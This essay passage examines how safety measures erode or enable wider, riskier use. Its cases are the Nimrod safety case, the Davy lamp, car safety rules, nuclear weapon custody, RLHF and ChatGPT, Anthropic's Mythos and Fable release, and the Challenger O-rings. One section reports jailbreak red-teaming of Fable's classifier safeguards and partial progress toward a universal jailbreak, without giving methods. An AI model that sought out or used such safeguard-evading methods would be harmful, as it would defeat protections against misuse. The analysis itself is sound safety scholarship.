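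Small firms can also let the procedure replace the goal. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod safety case with the food safety plan of a butcher whose products caused an outbreak of illness. The plan mentioned quality awards the business did not have and a physically impossible rate of cooling meat. It left out the handling of bought-in products, which caused the outbreak. The inspectors missed all of this.

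Whether the Nimrod counts as erosion is harder to decide. The ministry was committed to keeping risks tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and the fire hazard was neither. Its staff marked the hazard tolerable without good evidence and the aircraft went on flying, which is consistent with erosion. But the RAF had flown Nimrods for three decades without a safety case, and it would almost certainly have flown this one in September 2006 even if nobody had written one, so the safety case wasn't really what permitted the flight. It did reassure people who might otherwise have kept looking for hazards, and it used up money and attention that could have gone to a proper search.

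*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, describes how the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years while repeatedly reorganising and supporting wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. A team of RAF inspectors had warned in 1998 that shrinking resources threatened the Nimrod's airworthiness, but officials dismissed the warning as "crew-room level" comment. One former senior officer told the inquiry that ambitious officers had once needed to master airworthiness, but by 2004 they needed to master their budgets. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures contributed significantly to the loss. People under such pressure would probably have skimped on any safety procedure, so not everything that went wrong can be blamed on the safety case as a method.

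Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep the safety case but rename the documents "Risk Cases", because the old name led people to assume safety and then argue for it. The services would write them in-house instead of paying industry, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would play a major part. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. He summed up the standard as SHAPED, which stands for succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

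The new name did not last, as the title of the Military Aviation Authority's manual shows. The new regulator also found that the old habits persisted. In the manual, it complains that safety cases are "all too often" just a store of evidence, with nothing to connect the evidence to a claim about safety.

### In defence of safety cases

Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The main argument for them is that every organisation has some reason for thinking its system safe, and that reason is easier to check when it is written down. Tim Kelly, an engineer whose work did much to shape the method, makes this point in his lecture slides (Kelly 2011) and adds that developers know their products better than regulators do. A regulator's checklist can omit a hazard peculiar to one design, but the designers should be aware of it.

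On this view, people in the Nimrod case failed to do what the method requires, and Kelly had described most of their failings in an article before the review. He warned against the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after the design is final. By then a serious problem would mean an expensive redesign, so they look for reasons why it doesn't matter. He also warned against treating the document as the goal, and against safety cases that nobody opens again. He recommends starting early enough to change the design and making sure that someone has the skill to challenge the argument. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) also emphasizes a better process, in which engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe.

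This reply is weak because almost any method works if everyone does it properly. What matters is how people do it when they are busy, short of money and keen for approval. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), three safety-case researchers at the University of York, reject some criticisms, such as the complaint that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry, because someone asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to notice the evidence that it is. They also concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. The main review relies on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners report their own experience, and success stories from big projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes".

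As Habli and colleagues point out, most other safety activities also lack good evidence of this kind, so the useful comparison is with what an organisation would otherwise do with the same effort. One alternative is a detailed set of rules for each type of system, which is easier to check but slower to change. The Nimrod crash can't settle the comparison, because only crashes lead to inquiries. If a safety case elsewhere prevented a fire by leading an engineer to move a hot pipe, there would be no report about it.

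Sujan and his co-authors (2016) reviewed six British industries and argued that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to set out their risks, not as a regulatory tool for proving that the risks are acceptable. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases for much the same reason. This approach would keep the benefit of a safety case and reduce the temptation to make it look good, because a document that only describes risks does not give anyone permission to go ahead. But someone still has to decide whether to fly the aircraft, and that person will probably want a document to justify the decision.

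### Have AI developers displaced military safety standards?

AI developers now write about safety cases as well. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that the developers have kept the terms of safety engineering but removed their meaning. Both are researchers at the AI Now Institute, an American organisation critical of the AI industry. In the institute's announcement of the paper, Khlaaf refers to "the erosion of tried-and-true evaluation approaches".

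In traditional engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept. Engineers turn this into a target, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets the target. Safety integrity levels are an example. Equipment at the lowest level may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest level no more than 0.01%. The filters of the imaginary developer Larch, which had to stop 95 attempts in 100, would just about reach the lowest level. (The comparison is rough, because attackers go looking for failures and a pressure valve has no enemies.)

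Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework has the developer set its safety target on the basis of a safety case. This reverses the usual order, in which the target comes first, and lets the company choose the standard it must meet. They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, the term means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers use it to mean probing a model for harmful answers, often without specifying who will use the model or for what. They argue that nobody can establish whether a system is safe in general, only whether it is safe for a particular use.

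Khlaaf and Myers West are right that the words have changed meaning, and their point about who sets the target is strong. But the older meaning was less settled than they imply. Habli and colleagues report that safety engineers disagree about what a safety case is and what it is for. Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss as speculative much of what the developers test for, such as whether a model could act on its own to cause harm. Tests for dangerous capabilities can still be worth doing, even if they show little about whether a model is reliable enough to help choose targets.

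They argue more broadly that the new practices are displacing established standards in military systems. They name MIL-STD-882, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, which requires engineers to eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the rest, and sets thresholds for acceptable risk. They also mean the military's usual testing sequence, in which evaluators check that a system meets its specification and then that it does its job in real conditions without unacceptable risk.

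Khlaaf and Myers West's main example of displacement is Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense set up to determine how to evaluate large AI models for defence. They say it tested the models' general capabilities and did not start from existing safety standards. When the task force finished, the department created a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" and has given few details of how the unit will conduct tests. They say the British government's AI Security Institute takes a similar approach. They contrast this approach with the position of Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

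This shows that some officials chose a new method of evaluation when an older one was available. It doesn't show that the new method displaced MIL-STD-882 in practice, which would mean that a military system entered service because of a developer's tests when the standard would have kept it out. Rathbun's warning suggests that the older caution still had some influence, at least in the Navy. It is also unclear how much the developers' vocabulary affected the officials' choice, since a department in a hurry to use AI might have skipped the slower procedure anyway.

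The paper also treats the older military methods as sounder than they sometimes were. The Nimrod had a traditional safety case, an independent adviser and a customer with decades of experience, and the hazard that proved fatal was on its list of hazards. A traditional safety case for a military AI system would be little use if its reviewers also signed it without reading it. Outsiders can't easily find out whether the armed forces are holding AI to their own standards because, as Khlaaf and Myers West point out, developers keep their work secret and the military classifies how it uses the systems.

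## When a safeguard opens the way to riskier use

A safeguard can work as intended and still leave more people hurt, because total risk is the risk per use multiplied by the number of uses. If a safeguard cuts the risk per use to a fifth and people then use the product ten times as much, the total risk doubles.

Suppose a heart drug kills 5 of every 1,000 patients, so doctors give it only to the 1,000 sickest people each year. Then a new blood test picks out most of the patients the drug would harm. The death rate falls to 1 in 1,000, doctors prescribe the drug to 10,000 people, and the drug kills ten people a year instead of five. If it also prevents 30 deaths in every 1,000 patients, it saves 300 lives a year instead of 30, and hardly anyone would want to go back. But if the 9,000 new patients have mild palpitations and would have been fine without treatment, the drug kills about nine of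 them each year and gives the rest almost no benefit.

The exchange is harder to defend when one group gets the benefit and another bears the risk, as when a chemical plant expands and its neighbours breathe the leaks. What the organisation promised also matters. The blood test is easily compatible with a promise that no patient will face more than a 5 in 1,000 risk, but not with a promise of no more than five deaths a year. Many commitments don't specify whether they limit the risk to each person or the total harm.

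Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safeguard by behaving more riskily, which offsets part or all of the safety gained. They may take more risk each time, as when a driver with better brakes goes faster, or do the dangerous activity more often and in places they used to avoid. Speed is limited by how fast people want to drive, but the number of times they do a dangerous activity can grow a thousandfold.

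### The Davy lamp

Coal miners once lit their work with open flames, which could ignite firedamp, the methane that seeps out of coal. An explosion at Felling colliery near Gateshead killed 92 men and boys in May 1812. Late in 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy found that a flame inside a cylinder of fine wire gauze would burn safely in explosive gas, because the gauze let air in but kept the flame from getting out. Miners first tested his lamp underground in January 1816.

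In 1829, John Buddle, a mining engineer who knew the collieries of the Tyne and Wear, described the lamp's results in *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* of the House of Lords. He believed that the lamp had reduced the kind of explosion it was meant to prevent. But the loss of life had stayed "nearly about the same" over the previous 34 years, and miners had had the lamp for scarcely half of that time. He attributed this to owners now working much more dangerous mines, which they could not have worked without the lamp. The lamp cost five or six shillings. Before it, the only alternative to a naked flame had been the steel mill, which gave a feeble light, needed two people taking turns and could still set off an explosion.

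Deaths per ton of coal followed a different course. In the lecture *Safety Underground*, the historian of science James (2015) reports that deaths per million tons in the north-east rose steeply before 1815, fell just as steeply afterwards, and then kept falling gradually except in 1844, when an explosion at Haswell killed 95. James agrees that the new lamps opened up deeper seams and raised output. Both findings can be true, because deaths per ton fall when the number of deaths stays roughly constant and output grows substantially.

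The lamp was only one reason for the digging. The Pitt Rivers Museum notes that explosions were already increasing towards the end of the 18th century because miners were following the coal deeper. Buddle was also not a neutral witness, since his account explained the deaths without blaming the owners or the lamp. The lamp's bare gauze broke easily, and a strong draught could push the flame through it. A parliamentary committee in 1835 blamed some disasters on "false reliance" on the lamp. Another found in 1852 that the same reliance had led owners to neglect ventilation, a second safeguard, which offset some of the lamp's benefit.

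In 1835 an explosion killed 102 men and boys at Wallsend, in a seam that could be worked only with the Davy lamp. An earlier explosion there had killed 52. The owners had never promised to leave the seam alone, so the case isn't erosion in the full sense, but the lamp had turned a place that people avoided into an ordinary place of work. Buddle told the inquest, the only public body looking into the deaths, that the seam was dangerous and required the utmost care. The coroner told the jury that whether it was wise to keep working the seam was outside their remit.

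Later safeguards did better, and safety improved at least as fast as use grew, even though the mines kept getting deeper. Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, found that European coal output grew sevenfold in those years while the risk of a fatal accident fell by 50% to 75% in every country they studied except Prussia. In France, accidents killed 169 miners in 1885 and about as many at the turn of the century, when there were two-thirds more miners, so each miner's risk had fallen by about 40%. Deaths from firedamp fell by three-quarters. Murray and Silvestre credit much of the improvement to better lamps and fans, which governments tested at permanent research stations and sometimes made compulsory.

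### Seat belts, brakes and Munich taxis

The modern argument began with the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1975 examined the safety equipment that American regulators had required in cars since the 1960s. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reviews Peltzman's study and later ones. The rules covered seat belts, padded instrument panels, stronger windscreens, steering columns that absorbed energy in a crash, and dual brakes. Peltzman used earlier accident figures to project how many people would have died without the rules, allowing for income, speed, alcohol and the number of young drivers. He concluded that the rules had not reduced the death rate. Fewer of the dead were in cars and more were pedestrians, and accidents that only damaged property increased.

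Peltzman's explanation was that safer cars make fast driving less dangerous, so drivers do more of it. Suppose a man's yearly chance of dying in his car is 10 in 100,000, and new equipment would reduce it to 6 if he drove as before. He drives a little faster and ends up at 8. He is still safer than he was, but a pedestrian on his route now faces a faster car and gets no protection from the new equipment. Peltzman's theory doesn't predict how much of the safety gain the man will give up by driving faster. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further with his theory of risk homeostasis, in which people adjust their behavior to return to a target level of risk. On that theory, the man ends up back at 10 unless something changes his target.

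Later studies mostly found that riskier driving offset only part of the safety benefit. Robert Crandall and John Graham repeated Peltzman's analysis in 1984 with data up to 1981, adding variables for the mix of roads, the share of lorries and the weight of cars. They found that pedestrian and cyclist deaths increased, but by far less than the number of lives saved inside cars.

Seat belt laws had similar results. After Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, Andrew Harvey and James Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They did not attribute the increases to risk compensation, because other causes were possible. William Evans and John Graham used data from all 50 American states for 1975 to 1987 and found about 8% fewer deaths in cars, roughly what engineers had predicted. In states with weaker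 enforcement, deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

These percentages don't cancel out, because they apply to groups of very different sizes. Suppose that of 1,000 road deaths, 700 are in cars, 170 are pedestrians, 110 are motorcyclists and 20 are cyclists. An 8% fall saves 56 people in cars, while the increases add about 21 deaths among people outside them. Even if careless drivers caused all the extra deaths, risk compensation would have offset less than two-fifths of the gain. But people outside cars might reasonably object that they never agreed to the added risk.

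A driver's choice of car can distort such comparisons, because cautious people may buy safer cars. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl avoided this problem by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes. These brakes stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour in 1985 and 1986. According to Vrolix, the cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference could easily have been chance. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more near-collisions.

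This is the best-known evidence that compensation can cancel the whole benefit of a safeguard, but it is weaker than it seems. Leonard Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, points out that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause in Munich were less severe than those they prevented, so the total harm probably fell. Taxi drivers, unlike most motorists, also earn more by driving faster. NHTSA, the American federal road safety agency, gave drivers instrumented cars for a month with anti-lock brakes and a month without, and found no significant difference in how they drove.

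Some of the lost benefit is unrelated to risk-taking. On wet roads in five American states, Evans found that cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car in front and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The obvious reason is that these cars stop faster than the driver behind expects.

Longer-term American results are still disappointing. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, estimated that anti-lock brakes had close to no overall effect on fatal crashes and reduced non-fatal ones by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks. Earlier government studies had found more deaths in cars with the brakes, according to Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009). By contrast, NHTSA associated electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, with 23%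 fewer fatal crashes in cars and 20% fewer in light trucks.

Compensation is therefore usually partial, and sometimes too small to detect, but it varies a lot with the safeguard. Vrolix describes the safety researcher James Hedlund's four conditions for compensation: people notice the safeguard, it affects how they do the task or how safe they feel, they have something to gain, and nobody controls what they do. For example, a driver may come to rely on strong brakes after feeling them work, but may forget that the car has stability control if it has never cut in.

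An organisation deciding whether to deploy a dangerous technology often meets all four conditions. It knows exactly what the safeguard does because it paid for it, possibly so that it could deploy the technology. The road studies also mostly measure how riskily people drive and provide less evidence about how much more they drive, so they are a poor guide to cases like the Davy lamp, where most of the extra danger came from opening new mines.

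### Nuclear weapons with the core inside

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces could receive a weapon only if the president ordered the commission to deliver it. President Truman refused a military request for custody in 1948, during the Berlin crisis.

The design of the early bombs made this arrangement easier. Their nuclear core was a removable capsule, which the crew inserted only in flight. Without it, a bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion, whatever happened to it, so the military could hold the casings while civilians held the cores. The removable core also made it easier to move weapons closer to their likely targets, according to the Pentagon's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). In 1950 Truman let the Air Force station bombs without cores in Britain,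 which left civilian custody formally intact. In April 1951, during the Korean War, he released nine complete weapons to the Air Force.

From the late 1950s, designers sealed the nuclear core permanently inside the weapon, because nobody could insert it into a missile in flight and bomber crews on alert were expected to take off within minutes. To make sealed weapons acceptable, engineers arranged the explosive so that a fire or crash setting it off at one point would not cause a significant nuclear explosion. They also added sensors that kept the arming circuits disconnected until the weapon had undergone something like a real launch or a long fall.

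Keeping the core out of the bomb had made an accidental nuclear explosion nearly impossible, whereas these features made it only unlikely. In March 1958 a bomber accidentally dropped a bomb without its core on Mars Bluff, South Carolina. The conventional explosive blew up and injured several people, but there was no plutonium to scatter. When a bomber carrying four sealed hydrogen bombs broke up over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the conventional explosive in two of them went off and spread plutonium over the area. The safety design did prevent a nuclear explosion, but keeping the cores out of the bombs would have prevented the contamination too.

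Meanwhile the American stockpile grew from 299 weapons in 1950 to 18,638 in 1960, according to figures the government later declassified. If every weapon had carried the same small yearly risk in 1950, engineers would have had to cut that risk 62-fold by 1960 to keep the total risk from rising. Sealed weapons also left the civilian custodians with little to do, because they could no longer keep the core separate from the rest of the weapon, and a custodian at an air base could hardly hold back a complete bomb that was already on an aircraft. The military had custody of most of the stockpile by the early 1960s and of the rest by 1967.

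In this case the safety features helped make wider deployment possible, but the government's reason for it was fear of a Soviet attack. It wanted large numbers of weapons ready at short notice and would probably have accepted a cruder design if necessary. The transfers were also legal, because successive presidents approved them as the 1946 Act allowed.

The coded locks, by contrast, came after deployment. By 1960 the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft guarded by a few American soldiers. Members of Congress who visited the bases late that year came back alarmed. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, known as permissive action links, for the weapons assigned to NATO, including those already there. Nobody could arm a locked weapon without the right code. The locks made the deployment easier to justify, and the number of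 American weapons in Europe kept rising, to about 7,000 later in the decade.

Although earlier changes had moved away from the 1946 Act, the locks probably served its purpose, which was to keep the decision to use these weapons in civilian hands. By the late 1950s, a civilian custodian at a crowded air base could do little to ensure that, and a lock whose code came from higher authority could probably do more. But the locks did not reduce the risk that a crash would release plutonium, which grew with the number of weapons being moved.

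### Human feedback and the chatbot

AI developers have had a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. People pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in a 2017 paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, as research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In one experiment they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula.

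The method also made language models much more pleasant to use. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that people preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 without this training, which was more than a hundred times larger. On tasks where the model should have used only the text it was given, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022 and attracted tens of millions of users within a few months. Although the error rate had roughly halved, use grew so fast that the total number of false answers must have gone up.

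Few people would call that a bad exchange, since the users also got many good answers. The more serious complaint is that ChatGPT set off a race. On this view, people who wanted to make AI safe supplied what made it profitable, and the money then brought dangerous systems closer.

Christiano replied in January 2023, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that the work had still been worth doing because researchers needed to get the simplest alignment method working before they could study its failures. He argued that human feedback mattered less to business than critics supposed, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that developers would soon have adopted human feedback anyway. He also thought that holding it back would have hidden what the models could do, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. But he warned against equating progress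 on human feedback with progress on alignment.

In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, disagreed. He thought ChatGPT had drawn a lot of money and attention into AI, and that this was largely because of human feedback. Christiano answered that OpenAI's earlier models trained on good examples were only modestly worse, and that building a conversational assistant anyone could easily try had mattered more.

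Christiano's point that imitation could have replaced human feedback is strong, because it means that withholding human feedback would probably have delayed a popular chatbot by months rather than years. It is weaker as a defence of the research programme, since the early teams did not know that a substitute would work so well. Nobody had promised to keep chatbots off the market until they were aligned, so no commitment eroded. The narrower claim that safety research enabled deployment in this case is fairly well supported.

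### Mythos in April, Fable in June

Anthropic made a more explicit commitment in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Willison, a software developer who thought the restriction reasonable, quotes the company's plan in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. Anthropic wanted users eventually to be able to deploy models of this class "at scale", but first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It would test these on a less dangerous model.

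On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had gone from judging no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. Fable cost $10 per million input tokens (the units of text a model reads), compared with the $25 Anthropic had charged its partners for Mythos Preview. The wider access and lower price would both increase use.

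The main new safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detect one, an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also began keeping all traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards, only to the approved partners.

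Anthropic published evidence about the safeguards with the release. With the classifiers on and nobody trying to evade them, the model made no progress on a set of hacking tests. Outsiders invited to break the safeguards spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats them for every kind of request. An external partner tried harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. But the British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test, and Anthropic conceded that it is probably impossible to rule out such methods. It hoped to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

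The company kept the April commitment, judged by its own terms. It had said what would have to change before a general release, and it then built the safeguards and tested whether they worked. In biology it tightened its rules, because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough. This is much closer to fulfilling a commitment than to taking greater risks because safeguards are in place.

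Even with excellent safeguards, a public release can lead to more total misuse than a restricted one. The April group consisted of vetted defenders, so hardly any of their requests can have been malicious. Suppose they made one dangerous request a year and the public makes 10,000. Classifiers that stop 99.9% of the public's dangerous requests would still let ten through, ten times as many as before. Nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real figures. In June the company summed up its April condition as "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", which doesn't specify whether the standard applies to each request or to the total. Public access also has real and widely shared benefits, since the same skills help programmers fix flaws and biologists design drugs. Those benefits might justify a small increase in total misuse, but the public can't check whether the increase is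 small.

The decision was also Anthropic's own, and its stated priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could", even if that meant safeguards that blocked too much. It then promised to narrow them as soon as possible, because they frustrated legitimate users. That is sensible if each narrowing rests on evidence about misuse as well as on complaints, since customers will report needless refusals but successful attackers will try to go unnoticed.

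Hedlund's last condition, outside control, did apply for a time. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, reported on 16 June that the White House had shut down Anthropic's flagship models, a week after the release. Anthropic later restored access to both. It has kept the split between general and restricted versions, and still warns on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available carries risks.

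## When a limit is moved by repeated exceptions

The ferry company's directors voted on every new wind limit. An organisation can also move a limit without deciding to. It allows an exception, nothing bad happens, and the exception becomes the starting point for the next one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book about the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board.

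Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that more than a year into her research, she examined the three most controversial violations and found that NASA's rules had allowed all of them. She had been looking for a case of misconduct, and the official report appeared to describe managers who knowingly broke rules to keep to a schedule. After this finding, she had to start again with the harder question of how careful people following procedures had launched a shuttle with seals they knew to be faulty.

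### Seals that should never have burned

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters from stacked steel segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. The second ring was a backup in case the first failed. According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

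In 1977, NASA required systems like this to be at least "fail-safe", meaning that the mission could still end safely after a failure. A test that year cast doubt on whether the joint met that standard. Under pressure, the metal parts bent away from each other, which could leave the second ring unable to seal the joint. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, recommended changing the design, but Thiokol's engineers doubted that the bending would cause serious trouble.

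The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with a ring burned to a depth of 0.053 inches, damage NASA called "erosion". Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982 NASA's managers accepted that the joint's second ring might not work once pressure had built up, and they reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup. The joint no longer met the fail-safe requirement, so in March 1983 they waived the requirement for it. Two managers told investigators that the waiver was meant to let the sixth flight go ahead less than a week later, but the official who signed it denied this.

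After the tenth flight, in February 1984, engineers found burned rings in two joints. They calculated that a burn could be at most 0.090 inches deep, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA cleared the next flight on that basis. In 1977 it had required a joint that could survive the loss of a ring, but it was now relying on a damaged ring to seal, with a margin of about 5%.

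Meanwhile, a safety check was making the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad ring, so they raised the pressure in stages to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger blast left holes in the putty, and during launch hot gas shot through them onto the rings. Engineers had found damage in the field joints, which connect the segments, on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights after the change. The share of flights with damage at the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. NASA and Thiokol both knew about the connection, but in August 1985 their managers told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying if every joint passed the check at 200 pounds and met two other conditions.

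By then, engineers had taken apart a nozzle joint from an April 1985 flight and found a more serious warning. The first ring had never sealed. It had burned to a depth of 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and the second ring had burned too. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, responded with a launch constraint, a formal status for problems serious enough to stop a launch. He then waived it for each of the next six flights and for Challenger's final flight.

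Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that the constraint required him to show at each review that any new damage was "within our experience base". But every damaged ring recovered after a flight added to that experience base, so the requirement became easier to meet as the record worsened. The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint, and the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that if the prediction for the nozzle joint had failed so badly, the similar one for the field joints was suspect.

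### Did anyone break the rules?

The Presidential Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time". Vaughan thinks this misreads how NASA worked. Its engineers called the shuttle experimental and expected some risk to remain after they had done all they could, so their procedure required them to state which risks they accepted. As a result, "acceptable risk" appeared in the paperwork for parts throughout the shuttle. A waiver was a signed record of an extra review.

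She repeatedly found the same sequence. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, analysed it, and officially accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. Each acceptance set a precedent for the next. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared the analyses behind the earlier approvals.

Vaughan gives two further reasons why nobody stopped this. First, engineers and managers alike regarded compromises between cost, schedule and safety as normal. A manager on the booster project told her that he spent far more time on the parachutes, because a booster that sank cost money and a burned ring did not. Second, an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is without anyone meaning to conceal it, which she calls structural secrecy. Thick files and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top.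 After a cold launch in January 1985, an 18-page analysis of the damage became a single page that left out the warning about low temperature.

Vaughan argues convincingly that people were sincere, but less convincingly that they followed the rules. A 1980 NASA letter said that a launch constraint should stand until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy's reviews concluded that damage might well recur but would be tolerable, which is a weaker standard. NASA's rules also required that his superiors be told about launch constraints, but the senior officials responsible for Challenger never heard about this one.

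The record fits the definition of erosion. NASA had ruled out flying with a joint that could not survive the failure of one ring, but it came to justify such flights by citing the leak check and the readiness reviews. Those who set the requirement would have wanted evidence that the joint was safe after one ring failed, whereas the tests mostly showed that a damaged ring could still seal. It is less clear how much the safety measures contributed. NASA was short of money and had promised frequent flights, so it might have found another reason to keep flying.

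### The "safety factor of three"

Officials also relied on an experiment in which a ring failed only when engineers cut into it as deep as its radius. The burns on the cold flight of January 1985 were only a third as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, objected that this got the idea backwards. Engineers may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, in case of heavier traffic or a flaw in the steel. If an ordinary load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed to do what its makers intended. Nobody understood why the rings burned more on some flights than on others, so nobody could rule out that the next burn would be three times as deep. Officials had a formula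 for predicting the damage, but they had fitted it to scattered measurements, some twice the predicted value and some half.

Feynman found the same habit in the shuttle's main engines. Originally, an engine could run for a given time only if two test engines had run for twice as long without failing. Then cracks began to appear in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The new rule let blades run for up to 1,375 seconds. When anyone complained that the factor of two had gone, the answer was that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and half of that was 1,900, which was more than the new limit. But two other turbines that had lasted at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, officials stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only completely broken blades, of which there had been none.

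Feynman conceded that the engines might have been safe on these terms, and a new blade design seemed to have fixed the cracking. All three engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Repeated exceptions can weaken a limit without causing an accident, and when they do, few people outside the organisation will hear about it.

### The night before the launch

The coldest previous launch was in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). The forecast for the morning of 28 January 1986 was 26°F (−3°C). In flight, a ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. Thiokol's engineers had tested how quickly a squeezed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

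On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers told NASA in a telephone conference not to launch below 53°F. The Presidential Commission's report describes what followed. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for a delay, admitted that he could not put a number on the danger. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, although he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules.

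Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then recommended launching. Lund testified that he had always had to show NASA that the boosters were ready, and only realised days later that this time he had been trying to prove they weren't. That was almost impossible to prove. A member of the Presidential Commission pointed out that an engineer who claimed to have proved that the cold would make the seals fail would have been wrong about five of the six joints.

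Better use of the existing records might have changed the outcome. The managers looked only at flights with damage, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission also included the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged the field joints, compared with three out of twenty at 66°F or above. NASA's safety staff could not suggest this comparison because, the Commission found, no one had thought to invite them.

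### What 24 safe flights can prove

Mulloy's 24 successful flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. If every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. This falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 0.117. So 24 safe flights rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 12% per flight. The true rate may have been much lower, but the flights alone could not show that.

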